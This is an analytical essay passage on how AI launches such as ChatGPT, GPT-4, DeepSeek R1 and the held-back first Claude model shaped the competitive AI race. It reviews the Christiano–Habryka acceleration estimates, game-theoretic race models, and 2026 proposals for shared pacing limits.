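Investors also learned something from later launches. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose share prices are sensitive to AI developments with those whose prices are not, around releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The sensitive companies outperformed by 1.7% over five trading days. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had a smaller effect. An important part of the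 sensitive companies' advantage built up gradually in weeks without releases, which suggests that investors also learn about AI progress in other ways.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

The best-known attempt to estimate how far ChatGPT brought AI progress forward in time was made in the comments under a blog post, less than two months after the launch. In the post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI. He had worked at OpenAI until early 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion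 of extra investment in AI capabilities. He argued that it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

Christiano thought this far too high. He said one could argue equally well for the importance of Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the original GPT-3 model and many other things, and that the shares credited to each would soon add up to more than the total. He asked Habryka how much total investment he had in mind.

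Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside large ones. He supposed that the total varies by about 50% between years, and that about half of this variation depends on how well products do:

0.5 × 0.5 × $200–500 billion = $50–125 billion.

His $10 billion for ChatGPT was then 8% to 20% of the variation due to products. Habryka found that reasonable for by far the most successful AI product to date.

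Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining AI investment so broadly. Once he did, he was probably happy to agree, since $10 billion is only 2–5% of $200–500 billion. He also corrected his own point about credit. When causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up to the square of the total variation, so the effects themselves can add up to more than the total. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

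Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money came in only one year. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A simple check gives a similar answer. Doing 2–5% more work over 52 weeks adds one to two and a half weeks of work, and progress usually grows by a smaller percentage than spending. Overall, Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

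Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He multiplied the effect of the money that followed ChatGPT by three to five because he thought it would go much more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, much of which pays for applications. Applied to Christiano's one to two weeks, this gives three to ten weeks. He then raised the estimate to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race, but he did not put numbers on that step.

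So they disagreed mainly about what the money would buy, and very little about the amount. The 2023 figures give the multiplier some support, since investors did move money from other kinds of AI to generative AI. Habryka made clear that the size of the multiplier was a guess.

### How the guesses look now

Habryka's estimate of total investment has held up fairly well at the low end. Private investment in AI was $104 billion in 2023, very close to his guess for new companies. The top of his $100–400 billion range for large companies looks too high, since the hyperscalers' entire capital spending was $154 billion and some of that went to warehouses. Another participant in the discussion had doubted that the money could be spent so quickly. At $300,000 per salary and two dollars of equipment for each dollar of pay, spending $50 billion at each of four companies would employ about 55,000 people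 per company, when their total workforces were 100,000 to 200,000. If the true total was near $200 billion, $10 billion was about 5% of it.

The $10 billion figure no longer looks too high. Generative AI companies alone raised about $20 billion more in 2023 than in 2022. Hyperscalers spent $262 billion more in 2025 than in 2023, so ChatGPT would have added $10 billion a year if it caused only about 4% of that increase.

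But these comparisons can mislead, because they credit ChatGPT with money that might have arrived slightly later anyway. Christiano had proposed asking how many dollars ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. Later spending figures, which nobody in the exchange had, make it possible to estimate this. Spending that grows by 72% a year grows by about 1% a week. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by one week, it therefore accounted for about $4 billion of the $416 billion that the hyperscalers spent in 2025. Four weeks would account for about $17 billion, and 8 to 16 weeks for between $33 billion and $64 billion. The extra $10 billion that began the argument corresponds to a little over two weeks.

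These are weeks of spending. AGI would move forward by fewer weeks, because progress also depends on ideas and skilled people, which money cannot supply immediately. The calculation also assumes the boom would have followed the same pattern if it had started later.

### How soon something else would have done it

The time until another release would have had the same effect puts a rough upper limit on all of these numbers. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such an effect because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If its launch would have had the same effect on investors and rivals, ChatGPT brought that effect forward by 15 weeks. Microsoft's new Bing, which ran on GPT-4, appeared only ten weeks after ChatGPT. The top of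 Habryka's range, 16 weeks, is longer than either interval, so it can be right only if neither launch would have been an adequate substitute for ChatGPT.

Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the new Bing might not have had the same effect. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success much more to its training for conversation with ordinary users and its easy access than to the strength of the model. OpenAI had sold software developers access to similar models for some time without causing a code red at Google, and without ChatGPT it might have offered GPT-4 in the same way. The new Bing might also have caught on slowly, because access to it was rationed.

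Habryka doubted replaceability for a different reason, arguing that no other laboratory had built what was needed to train a chatbot with RLHF. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow, which was trained with human feedback, is a counterexample, but a weak one by Habryka's standard because Geoffrey Irving, who helped create it, had also worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Habryka later cited the new Bing's erratic behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough to sell. He believed Microsoft had trained Bing without RLHF, based on another commenter's guess.

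If he was right, a competing chatbot of similar quality might have taken considerably longer to appear without OpenAI's research. That is a reason to think RLHF mattered, but a weaker reason to think the release of ChatGPT did, because OpenAI already had the method and was going to use it in GPT-4 anyway.

An acceleration of a few weeks seems more likely than one of several months, although the evidence cannot rule out the larger figure. With three years left before a dangerous capability, society would have to adapt 2.6% faster to make up for Christiano's upper figure of four weeks, and 11% faster to make up for Habryka's figure of sixteen weeks (see the earlier table).

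### More companies in the race

Habryka worried less about lost time than about ChatGPT increasing the number of companies trying to build AGI. He considered Google and Microsoft much less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, which had kept considerable independence from large corporations. He also thought regulation would probably be much harder to pass once two such powerful companies had committed to AI. Christiano suggested that more people entering the field might matter more than the timelines.

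Another commenter expected the opposite on regulation, arguing that very large companies often welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, and that alarming products might lead the public to support regulation.

Many companies have entered the field since ChatGPT's release. Stanford HAI counted 3,499 newly funded AI companies in 2025, 71% more than the year before. Few of them will train a frontier model, and investors are concentrating their money, with 28 deals above $1 billion in 2025 compared with 15 in 2024. But some of the newcomers are serious contenders. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion in its first large funding round. Investors probably would not have made such a bet before ChatGPT, although by 2025 they had many other reasons to make it. An estimate of how many weeks ChatGPT brought progress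 forward does not include the harm from having more contenders.

### Whether delay only stores up a jump

Christiano argued in his post that much of the time gained by holding back AI would be lost again later. If researchers avoid making models more useful, people will underestimate them for longer. Progress then slows for a while but speeds up abruptly when people discover their mistake, which is the danger of a capability overhang. If he is right, a week of acceleration loses less than the full week counted so far.

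Christiano made a similar point about money. Suppose developers hold back their spending, and the largest training run costs $1 billion when AI is close to transforming the world. A rich company could then spend ten times as much and make a sudden leap. If the largest run already costs $10 billion, the same leap requires $100 billion, which is much harder to raise. He also expected most of the useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so time gained years earlier is worth less. In a footnote he added later, he wrote that bringing "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did not do major harm, partly because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks.

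Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, replied within weeks with *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). The essay rejects the distinction on which the argument rests. It argues that closing an overhang requires finding out what existing models can do, which is the same thing as advancing capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out its reasoning in steps. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of the technique outside a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game. Once it became widely known, companies began to train models to reason this way, and the models improved a great deal. In Conjecture's view, the years of obscurity had slowed progress considerably.

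This is a good example of how an overhang can last for years without closing by itself. It also fits the later history of AI, in which models that reason at length became one of the main sources of progress. But it does not show that the delay was a net gain. If someone had first discovered the trick in 2026, with far stronger models available, the jump would presumably have been larger.

Conjecture also argued that a small push early in an exponential process has large consequences later. This is true of the level of capabilities on a given date, because the gap between two exponential curves widens over time, but not of the date a given capability arrives. If ChatGPT moved the whole curve three weeks earlier, every later milestone would arrive three weeks sooner. An early push can bring milestones forward by more than a late one only if both add the same amount of progress, because that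 amount takes longer to achieve when progress is slow.

The essay makes two more points that do not depend on the curve. The first is that nobody knows in advance which capabilities of which models will be dangerous, so each advance carries some risk of catastrophe. The second is that people gain money and prestige by advancing AI, so they will tend to find reasons to think it is safe to do so. Conjecture therefore wanted a much higher standard of proof for arguments that advancing AI is safe. This seems a fair warning about the motives of anyone who profits from a launch, but it does not settle whether the overhang argument is correct.

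People can catch up on knowledge faster than they can build data centres. ChatGPT corrected a widespread underestimate of language models within weeks, and a later launch could have corrected a larger one just as quickly. Google invested little for several years and then raised its spending very steeply, which looks like the catch-up that Christiano described, but the increase did not begin until a year after its code red. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, was still reporting delays in the delivery of computing capacity and "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). If the boom had begun later, companies would have met the same shortages later, and they could not have made up all of the lost time by spending faster. The overhang argument is therefore stronger as a warning about sudden changes in what people believe and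 do than as a reason to think that delay gains nothing.

### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

Before it launched GPT-4, OpenAI was worried about "acceleration risk" and tried to predict it. The term included falling safety standards and the spread of bad norms as well as faster progress. The company recruited forecasters based on their records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

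The forecasters predicted that changes such as waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI gave the direction of these effects but not their size, so the forecasts don't show whether Habryka's or Christiano's number is closer to the truth. But they are evidence against the view that a launch makes no difference because the race would continue anyway.

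OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day, rather than wait the further six months until September. It had already spent time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, six months in one version of its account and eight in another. It gave concern about acceleration as one of its reasons. It is unclear how much of that time OpenAI would have needed for testing anyway, or whether the forecasts changed any of its decisions. The company never explained why it rejected the longer delay.

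OpenAI did explain why it doubted quiet publicity would work. It had learned from recent launches that this approach could have limited effect, especially when a product gave people easy access to something new. OpenAI did not name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description well, since users publicized it themselves by posting their conversations online. A developer that wants to avoid alarming its rivals therefore has to act earlier, when it decides whether and when to release, because quiet publicity can do little once the public has the product.

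OpenAI also examined how GPT-4 might affect competition between countries and concluded that the most likely effect was greater demand for competing products abroad. That demand would bring more developers into the race, as Habryka had feared, and a quieter announcement by OpenAI would do little to prevent it.

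## What a launch tells rivals, and when that makes a race riskier

A launch can show rivals that a capability is possible, that customers want it and roughly how far ahead the leader is. Google already had LaMDA when ChatGPT appeared, so it learned a lot about demand but little about what was possible. OpenAI learned from Gemini 3 that its lead had shrunk or disappeared. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a Chinese company was close to the frontier and, because DeepSeek published its method, how it had got there.

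A launch is poor evidence of how far ahead a company is. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training three months before it released ChatGPT, so anyone who judged the company by ChatGPT would have thought it less advanced than it was.

Several researchers have used game theory to study how such knowledge changes rivals' behavior. Their models differ on whether it makes a race more dangerous, and much of the difference depends on how much a small lead is worth.

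### A race in which the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

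Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is how much worse it considers losing to a rival than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the private condition, each team knows only its own capability. In the public condition, every team knows everyone's. A launch moves a race some way from the private condition towards the public one.

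With two teams and public information, a few lines of algebra give the leader's safety level. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. If the other team lets it win, that team can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. To overtake, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI then works with just under that probability. It therefore stays behind as long as

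(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the other team to overtake. In the paper's formula, it therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 when e = 1 and 0.6 when e = 0.5, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. When e = 0.5, the other team gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and slightly less than 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 by overtaking, so it has no reason to try. If the leader had chosen a safety of 0.7, the other team would have got 0.35 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would have cut its precautions to win.

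In the private condition, a team in a two-team race chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, so only weak teams take risks. If neither team knows its own or its rival's ability, both choose µ/(2e), with the same maximum. A high µ means that ability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster under the paper's formulas for two teams.

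| Range of capability (µ) | Cost of losing (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In four of the six rows, the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. For example, if µ = 4 and e = 1, the teams' capabilities might be 3.9 and 3.8. A team that knows only that it is very strong takes full precautions, because its rival is probably weaker. Once both teams learn that the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

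Information can also reduce the risk. If the teams' capabilities are 1 and 0, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when it can't see its rival's capability and complete safety when it can. Whether information raises or lowers the risk overall depends on µ. In the private condition, a disaster requires both teams to be weak, while in the public condition they only have to be close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that both are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², faster than the chance that they are close, which falls in proportion to 1/µ.

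The fourth row of the table contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The body of the paper makes an exception to that claim for races with low enmity and a low µ.

The model also partly supports Habryka's worry about the number of competitors. With µ and e both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster in the public condition from 67% to 83%. In the private condition, extra teams can reduce the danger when µ is high, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

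### Races in which luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They study two states, and the probability that state i beats state j is

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant. The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss. At m = 6 a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As m grows without limit the higher score always wins, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/e, as Armstrong and colleagues found.

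The two papers agree that states are safest, or at least no worse off, when none of them knows any state's capability, including its own. They differ on whether it is safer for states to see each other's capabilities. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive and the states are hostile. In their worked example, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, states take fewer risks under public information until the decisiveness parameter, m, reaches 6. Even above that point, the added risk from public information may be modest. For the same enmity and maximum capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe a perfectly decisive race, give a chance of disaster of about 49.5% under both public and private information.

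Luck has this effect because it lowers the reward for cutting corners. Two evenly matched states that can see each other take large risks for a small edge, but they quickly stop once luck matters enough that a small edge no longer decides the race. States that can't see each other increase their safety more slowly as luck matters more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had given its own programme low priority, put up a satellite four months later. The public demonstration led a close rival to hurry. Also in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the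 Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented this race.

The researchers chose these cases to fit the model, and both involve the same two rivals in the same month, so they are weak evidence for it. But the missile case shows how an impressive claim that nobody can check may be worse than either secrecy or proof. An AI company that publishes test results for a model nobody else can use makes this kind of claim, though with far better support than Khrushchev had.

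A launch can also make the race more decisive, because proof that something is possible makes rivals more confident that extra effort will pay off. Better estimates had a similar effect on the American atomic bomb project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily and pressed on despite one physicist's fear that a test could ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype can make rivals just as confident even when nothing has been proven.

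### What news about the prize does

These two models hold the value of winning fixed, but Google mainly learned from ChatGPT that the market was bigger and closer than it had thought. The model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) centres on the distance to the prize. Developers earn a little in each round of competition and compete for a very large prize at the end. Those who skip precautions move faster but risk a setback in which they lose everything.

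When the prize is near and skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers choose to be safe once the risk of a setback exceeds 78%. Below 33%, they gain as a group by being reckless. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but each has a reason not to be, much as in the prisoner's dilemma that Dario Amodei uses to describe the industry. When the prize is far off, ordinary earnings matter more and careful developers usually do better. A launch that persuades companies a huge prize is near could therefore make them less careful, even if they learn nothing from it about who is ahead. These thresholds are based only on the developers' own gains and losses. If the public bears part of the damage, precautions are worth taking at lower levels of risk.

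Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition itself. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms top human experts in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they spend 50% and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrative.

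Gan asks how much danger a month of delay has to remove before a company accepts it. Under the common rule the threshold is 0.25% of cumulative hazard, which reflects only the companies' preference for earlier profits. For a racing company it is 8.3%:

0.25% (earlier profits) + 0.50% (danger the company imposes on others and ignores) + 7.5% (better odds of winning the prize) ≈ 8.3%.

The 7.5% comes from a calculation, not a measurement. Gan assumed that companies would spend 50% on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The calculation does show that impatience and disregard for others can't explain such a fast race in this scenario.

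The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the method. No single figure is correct, because the contest and companies' failure to count all the danger they create multiply each other's effects. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes companies count all the danger, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%.

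Gan doesn't model a launch, but he does vary the size of the prize for commercial leadership. When that prize makes up a quarter of what the companies stand to gain, instead of half, they spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the model is even roughly right, what managers believe about the market could matter at least as much as what they know about a rival's lead. In that case, ChatGPT's most worrying effect on the race was to reveal how much demand there was.

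One company can't do much about this alone. If one of Gan's three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three followed the rule.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common rule's pace if each immediately published all its capability findings. The danger Armstrong and colleagues found in openness concerns a different kind of information, which is how strong each team is. Two evenly matched teams that know each other's strength can still overtake each other by cutting corners, but nobody can get ahead if every discovery reaches everyone immediately. A product launch shares much less than that, because rivals see what a system does but mostly not how the developer built it. R1 came closer to full sharing, though DeepSeek's publication also helped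 developers in other countries, an effect Gan leaves out.

### How well the models fit AI companies

The race to sell chatbots has not been very decisive so far. Google opened Bard almost four months after ChatGPT's launch and still became a serious threat to OpenAI three years later. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals in such a race are safer if they know where the others stand. A race to automate AI research could be much more decisive, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research might quickly extend a small lead. Disclosing where each company stands could then do more harm.

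Companies know less about each other than the public condition assumes. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Rivals who judged Anthropic's progress only by its products would have been some months out of date.

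In all these models except Gan's, a developer gives up safety to gain speed. Google's lower bar for fairness is some evidence that this happens, and so is a statement from Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that when he left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But competing does not always require an equal sacrifice of safety, since training with human feedback made ChatGPT both better behaved and more popular. The harm from a chatbot released too soon also falls mainly on its users, whereas a disaster in the models hurts every competitor. The models therefore apply better to future systems than to Bard.

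For most companies, losing to a rival is probably much less bad than a catastrophe. Google would lose a lot of money if Anthropic beat it, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic. Governments may fear losing to a foreign rival much more than companies fear losing to a competitor. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A launch that politicians treat as news about China, as they did with R1, is therefore more worrying than one that mainly threatens a competitor's sales.

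The model by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out promises between teams, because each team chooses its safety level only once. Real companies can watch each other and respond, so they can also use information to check whether a rival is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

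### Proposals for shared limits

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that companies normally guard closely, partly to make such an agreement possible. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

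Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but writes that shared safety measures are more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, which no product launch had shown the public so clearly.

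On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the wider proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They still welcome commercial competition, which they say drives progress and prevents power from concentrating. So they hope companies will keep competing to sell products while the race to build stronger models is restrained. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what they called "a real competitive cost".

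Downes (2026), who writes on education and technology, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but an evolving limit depends heavily on who decides when to move it, and The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought a limit on perplexity would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development. They pointed out that companies could game it, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would understate its ability.

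Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he doubted that loss could serve as the limit. Each company measures it on its own private code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Loss also ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's o3 also has about the same loss but scores 149. Kaplan warned that a cap on the earlier stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

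Gan's model suggests the same problem. His common rule covers all capability research, so nobody can gain an edge while following it. If a rule covers only one stage of training, the race continues in the others. Companies would also be tempted to break a voluntary limit, since any of them could improve its odds by secretly speeding up. Gan expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, because it requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

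Kaplan's post raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. They could confirm that a company was respecting a limit without telling its rivals exactly how close the race was, which is the information most likely to make evenly matched competitors careless. Publishing the figures removes that protection. Disclosures can also encourage developers with fewer chips. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed at about the same time that most Claude models released in 2026 had needed less computing power than people assumed.

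Companies that are behind would need their own reason to accept a limit. *The IAEA Solution*, another study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the rival that is behind agrees to stay out of one kind of technology. When the rewards for leading are high, such a pact works for some gaps between the rivals but not others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had offered that kind of exchange by 7 December. In an interview MIT Technology Review published that day, Pachocki was still urging rival companies to agree on "a stopping point".

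## Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model

Pachocki wants rivals to agree on limits partly because a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a competitor. Anthropic took that risk in 2022, when it chose not to release a chatbot that was working months before ChatGPT appeared. The decision probably cost the company a lot of money. It is much less clear that holding the model back delayed the race, because rumours about it may be one reason OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did.

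### What Anthropic held back

*Core views on AI safety*, a statement of strategy that Anthropic published on 8 March 2023, says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. It says Anthropic had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. Both statements come in a passage explaining that Anthropic publishes little of its research on capabilities because it does not want to speed up progress in them.

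Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT's launch and at a time when Anthropic had roughly 50 employees. Both dates could be right, since a developer first trains a general language model and then spends more time turning it into a chatbot. Anthropic can take credit for at most six months of delay before ChatGPT's launch if Claude was ready at the end of May, but only three if it was ready at the end of August.

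As far as is publicly known, only Anthropic's staff used the model at first. By early 2023 a few partner companies, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, were testing it too. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4, but customers had to apply for access. The company opened its own chatbot website to the public in July, but only in the United States and Britain.

Amodei has since talked more about the race than about the research. In a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that a release would set off an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. This is compatible with the 2023 explanation, but Anthropic gave both explanations after ChatGPT came out, so it is hard to tell how much each reason mattered at the time.

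In the same interview, Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He had sounded less sure in 2024, when he told Perrigo that he suspected holding the model back was the right thing to do, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Both the benefit and the harm may be smaller than that, because Anthropic might not have been able to afford as many users as ChatGPT attracted. In a New York Times column reproduced in Picciano's *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023), Kevin Roose estimated that ChatGPT was costing OpenAI millions of dollars a week, and it still often ran out of processing power. Anthropic rationed access to Claude in March 2023, when the race was well under way. It would probably have done the same six months earlier,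 and a rationed chatbot would have won fewer customers and alarmed Google less.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that let people try it. Roose reports that in mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks instead. The staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. According to Roose's sources, some executives had worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. They also reasoned that an older model could collect feedback to help improve the new one.

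Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI, that rumours about Anthropic's chatbot prompted OpenAI to launch ChatGPT, although Anthropic had no release planned. If she is right, Anthropic's model helped to start a race even though the company was holding it back to avoid one.

The two accounts are consistent, but they don't show how much Anthropic mattered. Roose's sources spoke of rivals in general, and OpenAI could also have been thinking of Google or Meta, which had released a chatbot called BlenderBot a few months earlier. Some people in AI safety suspect that someone at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but this is a guess.

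OpenAI does not seem to have expected a race. BlenderBot had flopped, and some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it was unwise to advertise such rapid growth. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, said in 2024 that nobody had told the board about the launch beforehand and that its members learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). The people running the company might have been in a hurry, or the launch might just have seemed minor to them.

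### How an unreleased model can hurry a rival

A company that fears being second acts on what it expects its rivals to do, which is usually a guess. Companies learn about a rival's strong model when employees change jobs or when the rival shows it to investors and testers. Amodei recalls that in 2022 "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful these models were. A rival's intentions are harder to discover, and reports of them are harder to believe.

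Suppose a company puts the chance that a rival will launch first at p. Being first is worth V more to it than being second, and bringing its own launch forward costs C, because the product will be less polished. It hurries if

p × V > C.

C was probably low for OpenAI. It already had a suitable chatbot, and it could call the launch a research preview, so a poor reception would have done little damage. If C was a tenth of V, OpenAI had reason to hurry if it thought Anthropic had more than a 10% chance of launching first. Anthropic's decision to wait made the actual chance very small, but it did not change OpenAI's estimate, which the rumours had presumably raised.

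Anthropic could have tried to lower that estimate by promising to wait, but a public promise would have revealed the model's existence to Google and everyone else. A private promise would have required trust between people who had parted badly. Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI about two years earlier, and someone who spoke with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. A private understanding between competitors about launch dates might also have broken antitrust law.

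### Whether the delay bought time

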